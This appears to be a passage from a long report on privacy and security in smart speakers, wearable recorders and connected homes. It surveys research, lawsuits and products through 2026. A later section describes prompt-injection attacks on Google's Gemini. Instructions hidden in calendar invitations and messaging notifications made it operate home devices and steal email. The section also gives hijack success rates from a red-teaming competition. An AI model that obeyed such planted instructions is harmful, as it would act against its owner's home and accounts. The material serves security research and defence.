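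Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of Echo owners had used the option. But only three Echo models offered it, and owners had to find it in the settings, so the low figure doesn't prove that hardly anyone cared. Asking people during setup would be a fairer test. Amazon's technical reason is stronger, since the language models needed for good conversation are too large for a cheap speaker. But a speaker doesn't need a large model to set a timer, and Amazon could have kept local processing for people who were content with simple commands. By removing the option, it moved closer to the single choice that Langheinrich had compared to blackmail.

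### Assistants rebuilt on language models

The new features were part of Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on language models. Amazon began releasing it in March 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Google started replacing its older assistant on home speakers with Gemini for Home in October 2025.

Both products kept the wake word, but it now limits recording less. Older assistants usually required it before every command, while with Alexa+ or in Gemini's conversational mode, a person can say it once and keep talking. The microphone therefore stays open longer and may pick up a remark to someone else in the room. The older laboratory tests counted only false activations, so they would have missed recordings that result from such remarks or from the greater number of follow-up questions.

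The assistants also use more than speech. Owners can give Alexa+ documents and emails to remember, and can ask it about footage from Amazon's Ring cameras. Gemini for Home can write descriptions of what Google's Nest cameras record, and subscribers can search these or receive a summary of the day. A parent can ask when the children came home. These features are a fairly literal version of Langheinrich's amplified memory, and of the activity log that troubled Bohn and colleagues. Ten years ago someone had to watch hours of video to find out who had visited, and that effort protected visitors' privacy fairly well.

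Deletion is harder when an assistant remembers facts. Suppose someone mentions a pregnancy to Alexa+ while asking for recipes. The audio, the transcript and a stored note about the person's diet are separate records, and deleting one may not delete the others. The government accused Amazon of keeping children's transcripts after the audio was deleted, at a time when those were the only two records.

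Language models could make false activations more or less harmful. When an older assistant misheard a conversation, it often failed to match the words to any function and apologised. A language model can interpret almost any sentence as a plausible request, and Alexa+ could act on it by ordering groceries, booking a restaurant or calling a car. But a model that can follow a conversation should also be better at detecting when nobody is addressing it, and Samsung's researchers used one for this purpose. Independent tests of the new assistants in ordinary homes would show which effect is larger, provided they counted mistaken actions as well as mistaken recordings.

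### Are speakers listening for advertisers?

Many people believe that their devices secretly listen to private conversations all day and use them to choose advertisements. There is good evidence for a different claim, that companies learn from what people deliberately ask an assistant.

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) set up nine Echo speakers, each with a new account and an assigned interest, such as fashion, pets or religion. They installed the 50 most popular Alexa apps in the matching category on each speaker and spoke to the apps with a synthetic voice. A tenth account had an Echo but no apps. The researchers then visited popular websites from each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show ads there.

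Installing the apps made no clear difference to the bids, but talking to them led to significantly higher bids for six of the nine interests. The median bid for the account interested in pets was about five times that for the account without apps. When the researchers asked Amazon for its data on the accounts, the company listed advertising interests for three of them. Some fitted well, such as fashion, but Amazon also listed pet supplies as an interest of the smart-home account.

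The paper's most striking figure, that bids were up to 30 times higher, comes from comparing the highest bids for the health-and-fitness account with the average for the account without apps. The health account was one of the three whose bids did not differ significantly overall, so the finding that bids did differ significantly for the other six of the nine accounts is better evidence. Amazon targeted advertising using a record of which apps people talked to. Iqbal and colleagues note that it did not use the voice recordings directly for this purpose, although it had patented the idea.

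For a later study, *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) asked Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri 24,530 questions over 20 months, using accounts that imitated kinds of people, such as the rich or the single. They then requested the profiles that Google, Amazon and Apple had built. Google and Amazon assigned labels based on the questions, sometimes days later and sometimes wrongly. Google also labelled some accounts that had never been used to ask a question. Apple produced no such labels.

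None of this required secret listening, because the researchers had addressed every question to the assistant. The evidence against constant listening is reasonably strong for the speakers of 2019 and 2020. Dubois and colleagues left their speakers unused for a week and measured how much data they sent. Amazon's and Google's speakers never sent data as fast as they did when answering a short question, so they were not continuously uploading audio in their usual way. The recordings listed in those two companies' customer accounts also matched the speakers' lights almost perfectly. The team found only four cases of a light without a recording and one of a recording without a light. It did not consider secret recording a significant risk.

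Some evidence points the other way. Xiaomi's speaker apparently uploaded sound with its light off, though to detect the wake word and not to sell anything. In 2023, Cox Media Group, an American media company, advertised a service called "Active Listening" that it said could target advertisements using conversations near people's devices. When journalists asked about it, the company said that it did not listen to conversations and relied on data from other firms. It may have been boasting to potential clients.

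The lawsuits against Apple and Google claimed more narrowly that recordings from false activations influenced advertisements. One plaintiff in the Apple case said he had discussed a surgical treatment privately with his doctor and then received advertisements for it. Apple replied in January 2025 that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles, and the absence of labels in Siri accounts is consistent with that. The claim is more plausible for Google, because it did build profiles from voice requests and a false activation can look like a request. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened, and the settlement means a trial won't resolve the question.

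An advertisement that seems to match a conversation usually has a simpler explanation than secret listening. Advertisers can use a person's searches, purchases and location, and people remember the one advertisement that matched a conversation more readily than the hundreds that didn't. Still, the older evidence against secret listening is becoming less useful. The speakers of 2019 could recognise only a few words on their own, so they would have had to send a lot of audio to listen secretly. A newer device can transcribe speech on its own, and a day's conversation takes up very little space as text, so measuring the volume of traffic would probably miss it. Researchers will need to examine the software, as Schönherr and colleagues did with the Echo.

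### A microphone that people bought

Langheinrich expected hidden sensors that other people had installed. The device that succeeded was the smart speaker, a branded object on a kitchen counter with a light to show when it was recording and usually a button to turn off the microphone. People bought it in a shop and connected it to their Wi-Fi themselves. Buyers therefore gave much better consent than Langheinrich had feared. The speaker was also easier to investigate because it was in plain view, and researchers could buy eleven of them and put a sensor on each light.

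Buyers knew about the microphone, but most could not have known that thousands of employees might hear the recordings or that transcripts might survive deletion. Langheinrich and colleagues had expected most people to trade privacy for immediate savings or convenience, because the threat of a future violation is vague and easy to ignore.

The person who buys a smart speaker chooses to have it in the room, but a child, a cleaner or a dinner guest does not. Langheinrich wanted buildings to broadcast automatically what they record, so that a visitor's phone could warn its owner at the door. No such system is in common use, so a guest has to notice the speaker, know what its light means and be willing to ask the host to unplug it.

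## Wearable devices that record everyday life

A wearable recorder goes wherever its owner goes, including into other people's homes, where it may be harder to notice than a smart speaker on a counter. In 2004, Bohn and colleagues discussed a wearable "memory amplifier" that would continuously record its owner's life in a multimedia diary. They saw its appeal for people who forget small details, but noted that the diary would be of little use without powerful search, since the owner would need to find one moment in an enormous amount of sound and video.

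Bohn and colleagues objected to more than the risk of leaks. Anyone the owner gave access to the diary could replay anything a companion had said in private. Even if nobody did, the researchers expected that dealing with people who never forget would change personal relationships. Police would also want the diaries, first to establish where a suspect had been and then to guess at the suspect's intentions from body sensor data. That could lead to laws that made deleting a diary a crime.

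Supporters of wearable computers replied that the device could keep all its data with its owner, on a belt or in a shirt. Bohn and colleagues thought that even a device that shares nothing still collects intimate details of its owner's life, and they expected people to feel watched once it began to anticipate what they would do next.

### Early cameras, Google Glass and Recall

Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge was already building a simple memory amplifier, the SenseCam, developed from about 2003. The camera hung around the neck and took a photograph roughly every 30 seconds, or sooner if its sensors detected a change, such as a person stepping in front of it. It recorded no sound. Most wearers were researchers, volunteers or patients, so few members of the public ever met someone wearing one.

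Many more people heard about Google Glass, a small computer with a camera and display mounted on a glasses frame. Google sold it to early users from 2013 for $1,500. Some bars and cinemas banned it, and its wearers became known as "glassholes". Google stopped selling it to the public in January 2015 but kept a workplace version until 2023. Its failure with the public is weaker evidence that people reject face-worn cameras than its reputation suggests, because Glass was also expensive, odd-looking and not very useful.

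In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows memory aid that takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the snapshots in ordinary words. Security researchers soon found that an early version kept text from the snapshots in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could copy. Microsoft postponed the release, encrypted the database and made Recall off by default. It released the feature to the public in April 2025.

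Criticism clearly improved Recall, but the changes mainly protect the owner. Someone who writes to a Recall user can't tell whether the computer has kept a picture of the message. For this reason, the developers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, made its Windows version block screenshots by default in May 2025. Recall had stored its snapshots on the owner's computer from the start, so the dispute supports Bohn and colleagues' view that local storage would not resolve concerns about privacy.

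### Camera glasses and pendants

Meta succeeded where Google had failed, with camera glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans. It launched them in 2021 and added an AI assistant in 2023. Companies shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026). Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) puts year-on-year growth at 127% and Meta's share at 81.3%. Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026) reports that a rival firm, Counterpoint, estimated growth of 263%. The two growth rates differ too much for either to be taken as exact, but both firms found that Meta dominated.

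Schoon (2026) points out in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* that sales of smart glasses rose through months of bad publicity. But sales don't measure how much people like recording. Meta (2026) says that millions of people use its glasses every day, and the first use it lists is listening to music and podcasts. In September it introduced models with no camera, starting at $349, according to Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). Growth may also be slowing. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, reported in October that wearables revenue had risen by 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), although that category includes its hearing glasses.

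These glasses are not yet memory amplifiers, because the wearer still has to press a button or speak to take a picture. Meta has been testing "super-sensing" prototypes that would qualify. They collect sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Owners could then ask an AI what they had seen or heard, but neither they nor Meta would have the raw recordings.

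Start-ups tried pendants and pins first, mostly without success. Humane sold a $699 AI Pin in 2024, and within a year HP had bought most of the company's assets and the pins had stopped working. Friend, a $129 necklace that listens all day and sends its owner chatty messages, advertised heavily in the New York subway in 2025, where people covered its posters with graffiti. Two other start-ups, Bee and Limitless, sold recorders meant as memory aids. Amazon bought Bee in 2025, and Meta bought Limitless that December.

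Meta's plans for its own pendant are close to the 2004 forecast. The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Is Building an AI Pendant That Listens to Your Day* describes an internal memo about a device that would continuously record conversations, summarise them and build a searchable memory. On 1 December 2026 Meta began selling the Muse Charm, a pocket device for taking notes and giving tasks to its Muse agent. It costs $299, and customers have to ask the agent to buy it for them (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*).

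Apple's Series 12 watch is now the nearest thing to a memory amplifier from a major company. Apple began selling it in September from $399, as TechSpot's *Apple's new Audio Intelligence turns the Watch into a listening device* (2026) reports, and by early December had released two listening features for it. Live Rewind displays a transcript of the last 15 seconds when the owner presses the watch's crown twice. Siri Recap listens during scheduled periods, which can cover a whole day, and writes notes on the conversations it hears.

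### How an agent uses a recorded day

A camera that takes a photograph every five seconds produces 8,640 pictures in a 12-hour day, far too many for a person to look through and expensive for a language model to reread for every question. The software therefore summarises the day in stages.

Apple's watch carries out the first stage itself. According to material collected in *Audio Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026), the watch holds the sound in an isolated part of its chip that neither the owner nor Apple can open, and never saves an audio recording. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reports that condensed text then goes to Apple's cloud. The owner receives a title, a summary and some key points.

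An agent needs two further stages, retrieval and a trigger. When the owner asks a question, the software searches the stored notes for related passages and gives them to the language model with the question. To make an unprompted suggestion, the agent also needs a stored condition, such as a time, a place or a topic, that prompts it to search and then decide whether to speak. For example, if an owner promised at lunch to send a colleague a document, the agent might find the promise at five o'clock and offer to send the document.

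*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory. It defines an agent as always on if its current behavior depends on what it accumulated before the current task, even if it runs only once a week. Such an agent can use stored information to act as well as to answer questions. A saved preference can fill in the details of a purchase, and a saved password can give the agent access long after its owner meant that access to end.

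A note can therefore cause trouble long after the conversation it came from. Suppose the colleague mentions at lunch that she can't eat shellfish, and the summary leaves out who said so. Weeks later the agent might remove the prawns from its owner's dinner order. To prevent such mistakes, Ding and colleagues want designers to be able to answer six questions about every stored item:

- what permits it to influence an action
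- whom and what it applies to
- whether anyone can revise it
- where it came from
- whether anyone can undo its effects
- whether the agent should treat it as evidence, a preference or a command

The shellfish note fails on at least the second and fourth.

### What survives a summary

Current systems retain the gist of a conversation better than its details. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier needed for a later action and still do well on a general test of recall. An agent might remember that its owner has a dentist's appointment next month but not the day. Its search may also rank an old summary above newer evidence if the summary matches the question more closely.

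Early reviews of Siri Recap suggest that it also has trouble distinguishing its owner's life from other people's. Tangermann (2026) reports in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* that Victoria Song of *The Verge* found it summarised TikTok videos playing on her phone as if they were part of her day. Apple chose not to train the feature on the owner's voice and chose to remove information that identifies speakers. Both choices protect privacy but make the notes less accurate.

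Researchers have also tested AI models' memory on long first-person recordings. For EgoLife, a benchmark published in 2025, six people lived together for a week wearing camera glasses and recorded about 300 hours. The best systems answered little more than a third of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while random guessing would get a quarter right. Those models are now too old for their scores to indicate much about today's models. Testing on long recordings is still the right method, because a model can do well on a ten-minute clip without any lasting memory.

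Ding and colleagues found much more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how they correct or remove it, though they say their collection doesn't cover all the literature. They describe deletion as often "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", meaning that the agent stops finding the item but related records may survive, as they can with Alexa+. They call rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad memory, the rarest capability.

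Some products have begun to address this. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that owners can tell the agent to forget specific things, see everything it has done and approve sensitive actions such as sending an email. These controls are sensible, and they would work better if forgetting a fact also removed the summaries and plans based on it. But only the owner can use them, so the colleague at lunch cannot find out that the note about shellfish exists or ask Muse to forget it.

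### Do bystanders notice?

Bystanders can object only to a recording they know about, and the devices differ greatly in how they signal one.

| Device | What it captures | Signal to people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Photos and video on command | Blinking white light |
| Apple's Live Rewind | Transcript of the last 15 seconds | Chime |
| Apple's Siri Recap | Notes on conversations, for up to a whole day | None |
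| Meta's super-sensing prototype | Continuous sound, and a photo every few seconds | Possibly none |

The devices that record for the longest time give the least warning that they are recording. A practical reason is that people would soon ignore a light that stayed on all day, but the signals are then missing where Bohn and colleagues' objections apply most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Meta's executives have discussed leaving the light off during super-sensing, although the plan could change.

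Meta's recording light has no off switch. Covering the light disables the camera, and in July 2026 Meta announced an update that disables the camera if someone destroys the light. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services. It rejected a loud shutter sound as impractical at a distance. That objection is fair for people across a street, but Apple's chime shows that a sound can at least alert people at the same table.

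A working light helps only if people see it and know what it means, and critics say that many don't. In the best experiment on this, which Berkeley researchers reported in 2015, fewer than half of the people working on a laptop noticed when its webcam light came on. Among those who sat in front of the laptop doing something else, only 5% noticed. A stranger's glasses are farther away and people have no reason to stare at them, so even fewer people may well notice their light.

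Siri Recap has already taken notes on people who had no chance to notice. Joseph Cox of *404 Media* was typing in a café while his watch took notes on a barista's conversation with other customers. According to Tangermann, the notes covered the customers' holiday plans, what some friends had done while drunk, and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard any of it and was shocked to read it. Apple had kept no audio, so his reaction supports the claim that careful storage doesn't remove the unease. The incident also suggests that these devices can capture things their owners never noticed, as well as things they might forget.

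### Do they object or behave differently?

Many people object when they know they are being recorded, but not all. For a study published in 2014, researchers at the University of Washington wore mock camera glasses in cafés and interviewed 31 people nearby. Most were indifferent or negative, and many wanted the wearer to ask permission first. The sample is small and from one city, so it can't represent the public, but the split is plausible and would explain how sales and complaints can rise together.

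The complaints have now led to lawsuits. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya who labelled data for Meta had seen footage from its glasses of people changing clothes, using the bathroom and having sex. Buyers sued in March, and on 31 August their lawyers extended the case to cover people who had never worn the glasses but appeared in the recordings (Hong, *‘Feeding the beast’*, 2026). The lawyers argue that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the recording or to let a company train AI on it. More than 70 people, both buyers and people recorded, have since brought another suit (The News International, *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns*, 2026). Another plaintiff alleges that his glasses recorded conversations although he never said the trigger words (Law360, *Meta Glasses Record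 Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*).

Meta disputes the allegations in the class action. It says that photographs and videos stay private unless the owner shares them, but contractors may review material shared with Meta AI, after filtering to remove identifying details. The bystander argument is strong whatever the court decides about the advertising, because a passer-by can't learn any of this from a blinking light. As a partial remedy, Techsponential suggests that Meta could process pictures taken for an AI question so that no person can view them, as Apple does with sound.

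There is much less evidence that recording changes how people behave. In the largest relevant experiment, researchers in Washington, D.C., randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers. The results, published in 2017, showed no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public. Officers and the people they stop have other concerns, so the experiment can't rule out an effect on a quiet talk between friends, but it is a reason not to assume one. Bohn and colleagues' prediction about personal relationships remains largely untested. A device that nobody notices can expose what people said but can't make them more guarded.

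### Diaries as evidence

Their prediction about the police came true with much simpler devices. In a Connecticut murder case, a man said that an intruder had shot his wife, but her Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, recorded her moving after the time he said she was shot. A jury convicted him in 2022. Few people would object to that use of the data, which is partly why it is hard to refuse investigators who demand such records.

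Deleting a personal diary has not become a general crime, but courts can stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. The order lasted until that autumn and affected millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

Apple's design leaves investigators no audio to request, only text notes. These would be poor evidence because they don't identify the speaker, so a note might describe the owner, a stranger or a video. An investigator could still use a note as a lead, but it could mislead them about someone who was merely sitting at the next table.

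### Help for memory and sight

The case for recording is strongest for people with impaired memory. In 2007 doctors and Microsoft researchers in Cambridge described a 63-year-old woman with severe amnesia after a brain inflammation. She wore a SenseCam on memorable days and afterwards looked through the pictures with her husband. She came to remember about 80% of the events, and still remembered most of them months later without looking at the pictures again. A written diary helped her much less. Few memory aids have helped anyone with her condition as much as the SenseCam helped her, but she was a single patient, and later studies of healthy volunteers found smaller benefits that faded with time.

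Help with sight is easier to reconcile with bystanders' privacy because, although the camera has to be on, nobody has to keep the pictures. Since late 2024, blind people have been able to call a volunteer through Meta's glasses, using the app Be My Eyes. The volunteer looks through the camera and reads a label or finds a door, and an AI can do some of this too. Apple's watch similarly alerts deaf people to alarms, doorbells and crying babies, and Live Rewind can help someone who missed a sentence without storing a whole day.

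Removing details such as names from a memory aid's records protects bystanders, but a forgetful person often needs those details. A woman with dementia may want to know which of her daughters is visiting on Sunday, and she can't learn that from a summary without names. Her family could agree to let the device recognise their voices and leave everyone else out of its records. When Limitless announced its pendant in 2024, it promised a similar mode that would not record a new voice until that person consented. Such a mode would suit a household or care home, where the same few people talk every day, and it would have kept the customers in Cox's café out of his notes.

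## The smart home under attack

A connected home can act as well as record, and an outsider may be able to make it open a door, heat a boiler or stop working altogether. SWAMI, the European project on the dangers of ambient intelligence, began its dark scenarios with a family facing this risk.

### How SWAMI wrote its dark scenarios

As Ahonen and colleagues explain, the researchers first read other people's projects and scenarios, most of which described how pleasant life would be. They discussed threats with outside experts, then met on their own to agree on outlines for four contrasting stories. They gave each draft a "technology check", to decide whether its devices were probable, and a "reality check", to look for press reports of similar events. All the partner organisations then reviewed the stories. The team also analysed the legal questions and presented the results to a second workshop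 of experts.

The footnotes contain the evidence from the reality check. In one story a hacker changes traffic lights, and the footnote cites a 2005 report that the American government had made it illegal to possess the transmitters hackers used for this. Other footnotes cite reports of hijacked home computers, a teenager who broke into Paris Hilton's phone, and a nun in trouble over a terrorist watch list.

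These precedents made the scenarios hard to dismiss as science fiction, but a team that looks for precedents also tends to find new versions of old crimes. *Shining light on the dark side of ambient intelligence* (Wright, Gutwirth and Friedewald, 2007) used the scenarios to work out safeguards and make recommendations to governments, industry and individuals.

### The Sebastiani family

Paul Sebastiani usually works from home for a private security company. One day he goes to the office for a meeting and forgets to close the door of his study. It should close by itself, but a folded carpet blocks it. Then his wrist device reports an intruder at home. The latest picture from his cameras is half an hour old, his teenage son Ricardo doesn't answer, and the guards he sends can't get into the security logs. The house no longer calls the police automatically because there were too many false alarms,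 so Paul decides to call them himself.

Before he can leave, his boss tells him that the police have asked for the company's data on him, apparently because he partly fits a criminal profile. His promotion will have to wait. Afterwards he sees a message that the company's default settings had held back. A blackmailer has locked the house systems and wants him to click a link to restore them.

Ricardo is safe in the study with his friends. The computer's iris scanner is an old model that can't distinguish a picture from a living eye, so a printout of his father's iris has fooled it. Using his father's identity, Ricardo gets round the parental controls, gambles, downloads pornography and spends 200 euros. He also opens the drinks cupboard, whose code is his parents' wedding anniversary.

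Ricardo's mother, Maruja, has asked her shopping assistant for a funny present for a friend who is getting married. She found its suggestions dull and told it to keep searching "until you find something really funny". While she is giving a presentation to a client, it sends her an advertisement for a sex product, and she accidentally displays it on the big screen. The automatic minutes record only sound, so her boss concludes she was badly prepared. She has also rushed to buy her daughter a computer game because the offer lasted only an hour, and the website has put spyware on her device.

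At lunch, advertisements keep appearing on the sleeve of her borrowed blouse. One is for a Chinese restaurant, although she dislikes Chinese food and already has a sandwich. Her software has no record of the sandwich because she paid cash. She blocks everything except emergency messages, so she misses two calls from her boss and an alert that a friend is in a pub nearby. Burglars later use the blouse's radio tag to find its owner.

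Ahonen and colleagues describe much of this as a loss of control, a rather broad term for two different problems. Better security might have stopped the blackmailer, but it would not have helped with the restaurant or the embarrassing present, because nobody had attacked that software. It was meant to do what Maruja wanted but got her wishes wrong.

### The bus crash in Florence

SWAMI's second scenario contains both kinds of failure. Martin and Barbara Schmitt, aged 77 and 75, are on a bus tour with other retirees from Germany and Austria. They wear health monitors that alert relatives and emergency services when something goes wrong. In Florence, "a kid" hacks the traffic management system, and the lights at a junction turn green in every direction. The bus swerves into a lamppost, and 24 passengers are hurt.

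The monitors then cause problems of their own. The Schmitts' daughter receives alarms from both parents but can't reach either for hours, because the devices block ordinary calls during a rescue and the hospital bans phones. Some monitors are incompatible with the Italian system, so the rescue centre counts only 32 people on the bus and sends too few ambulances. One uninjured man nearly gets an injection because he has picked up somebody else's monitor.

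Monika Klein, who is 84, has an outdated monitor because her insurer refused to pay for an update. The paramedics have no data on her, and she tells one of them that she isn't in pain, only exhausted. They leave her on a bench by the road, and she dies of internal bleeding on the way to hospital.

The hacker caused the crash, but Mrs Klein might have lived if the paramedics had still been able to make a simple diagnosis without their devices. Ahonen and colleagues conclude that vital public systems need a conventional back-up. This recommendation is probably more useful than any advice about hackers, because buses also crash for other reasons.

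The young hacker was plausible. In January 2008 a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, used a modified television remote control to switch the points on the city's tram network, derailing four trams and injuring twelve people.

### What attackers did to real homes

Most criminals who broke into household devices wanted to use them without disturbing the owners. Mirai, a program that spread in 2016, searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, and tried to log in with about 60 factory-set username and password pairs. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices, a network known as a botnet, and attackers could order all of them to send traffic to one target at once. In October 2016 such an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

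Owners of cameras infected by Mirai had little reason to notice, because the cameras kept working. SWAMI had described the household as the victim, but Mirai used household devices to harm other people. Later networks were much larger. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which had infected more than ten million television boxes and similar devices, many of them before they were sold.

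Hijacked cameras have probably done the most harm to people in their own homes. In a 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's camera company, the American government said intruders had broken into about 55,000 customers' accounts. Some intruders used the cameras to insult or threaten the people they saw, including children. In late 2025 South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of hacking about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses, in some cases to sell sexual footage.

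Blackmail like Paul's has been much rarer. Ransomware, which locks a computer system until its owner pays, became a large criminal business, but it mainly struck hospitals, companies and city governments, where every hour of delay loses a lot of money or puts lives at risk. The closest match to the Sebastianis' house may be an Austrian hotel that paid about 1,500 euros in 2017 after ransomware stopped it from programming new room keys.

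Ransomware has locked families out of their files. In 2022, for example, ransomware called DeadBolt locked thousands of storage devices in homes and small offices. Researchers also showed that they could hold a thermostat and a coffee machine to ransom, but criminals have had little reason to copy them, because an owner can replace a coffee machine more easily than family photographs.

Attackers have also targeted refrigerators, though in shops rather than homes. *From the De Martino case to blocked refrigerators* (Williams, 2026) reports that two pro-Russian groups crashed the cooling systems of hundreds of supermarkets across Europe by exploiting obsolete software. Such groups tend to exaggerate, so the number of supermarkets affected is uncertain.

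Ricardo's tricks have proved easier to repeat than the blackmailer's. In 2017 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, fooled a Samsung phone's iris scanner with a printed photograph and a contact lens. That autumn a ten-year-old boy in New York unlocked his mother's iPhone with his own face. Ahonen and colleagues called intrusion by people who know each other the "little brother" phenomenon. Domestic abuse is a much more serious form of it, and passwords don't protect a victim whose abuser installed the system. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that abusers were using apps to change the heating, lights and locks in their partners' homes.

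The usual advice still works fairly well against strangers. *Could your smart home devices be hacked?* (Stoddard, 2026) recommends strong passwords, regular updates and turning off unnecessary features. These precautions would have stopped Mirai and many of the Ring intruders, and some laws now forbid the shared factory passwords that Mirai relied on. But these precautions offer little protection when an attacker sends instructions to an assistant that already has the owner's permission to run the house.

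### Instructions in a calendar invitation

In 2025 Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach operated the devices in a Tel Aviv apartment without stealing a password. According to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), they put instructions into the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When they asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to summarise the week's events, it read the instructions along with the appointments. Later in the conversation the lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and the boiler came on.

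In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model looks up. The model receives this material and its owner's request as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations among the possible hiding places. The attack is most dangerous when the model can also operate devices or accounts.

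The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, including stealing email and starting a video call. They rated nearly three-quarters of the threats they analysed as high or critical, but thought Google's fixes could bring the risk down to medium or lower. They had told Google about the problem in February 2025, six months before they presented it publicly. Google added software to detect suspicious text and made Gemini ask for confirmation more often. Andy Wen, a security manager at Google, objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through the subject line of an email or the title of a document.

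SafeBreach soon found another way to attack Gemini, through notifications from messaging apps. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes how Gemini, while reading messages aloud, could receive instructions that its owner never heard. Drivers were especially exposed because they rely on voice. SafeBreach reported the flaw in August 2025, Google fixed it in November, and the details came out in June 2026.

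### The state of defences in 2026

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that engineers can't solve indirect prompt injection once and then leave it. Google's staff, outside researchers and automated software look for new attacks, and another program generates variations on them to train and test the defences. Google also puts fixed rules around the model, which can require the owner's confirmation, remove unsafe links or restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another. Gavish reports that Gemini itself has become better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no figures.

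For a home, the fixed rules are probably the most dependable layer. If a person has to approve opening a window, the window stays shut even when an attacker has fooled the model. Constant requests for approval can tire people, so it makes sense to require it only for doors, windows and heating.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents used software tools, wrote code and operated computers, so the rates may not apply to homes, and the companies have since released newer models. Still, even a 0.5% success rate is reassuring only if attackers get few attempts, and they can send many calendar invitations for free.

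Collecting more attacks may not lower that rate. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more examples left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. Google's generated variations could have the same weakness if they differ only in wording. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

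### Demonstrations and real attacks

There appears to be no public record of a criminal using prompt injection to operate the devices in a stranger's home. Google said that nobody had exploited the calendar flaw maliciously, and Wen called real prompt injection attacks of any kind "exceedingly rare" in 2025. Lists of AI incidents can give a different impression. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) describes exploitation that took place in demonstrations, although its title sounds like a report of a crime.

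The broadest evidence comes from web pages, where an attacker can leave instructions for any agent that visits. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a site's owner or contributors can plant them too. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's researchers published a search in April 2026 of an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google explains that many of the early matches were false alarms from articles and research papers about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the real ones included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve search rankings and some malicious attacks.

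A small number tried to make an agent send out private data. The researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, say they saw no significant amount of advanced attacks, and infer that attackers had not yet adopted published methods at scale. The search left out social media and could not have found a poisoned calendar invitation, since calendars are private. Its findings may also be going out of date. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools to use against agents.

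Household lights are an unlikely target for a thief, who can make more money from an agent with access to email or a bank account. Someone with a grudge, such as a former partner, seems a more plausible attacker, because that person already has the victim's email address and may only want to frighten them.

### When a person and the sensors disagree

A language model should understand "funny" better than Maruja's shopping assistant did. But in a home, it must also combine what people say with what sensors measure, and these often conflict. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) built 252 such conflicts for *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*. In one type, a smartwatch's readings indicate that its owner is walking, but the owner claims to be sitting. The model had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers generated the sensor data so that the sensors were always right.

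Some conflicts used raw numbers from motion sensors. Others used a log of movements, doors and appliances in a home, or health readings with labels and the person's normal values. Each cell of the table gives the share of answers that agreed with the sensors, then the share that agreed with the person. The rest agreed with neither.

| Model | Raw motion readings | Home event log | Labelled health readings |
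|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% / 100% | 10% / 90% | 55% / 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% / 90% | 10% / 83% | 5% / 12% |
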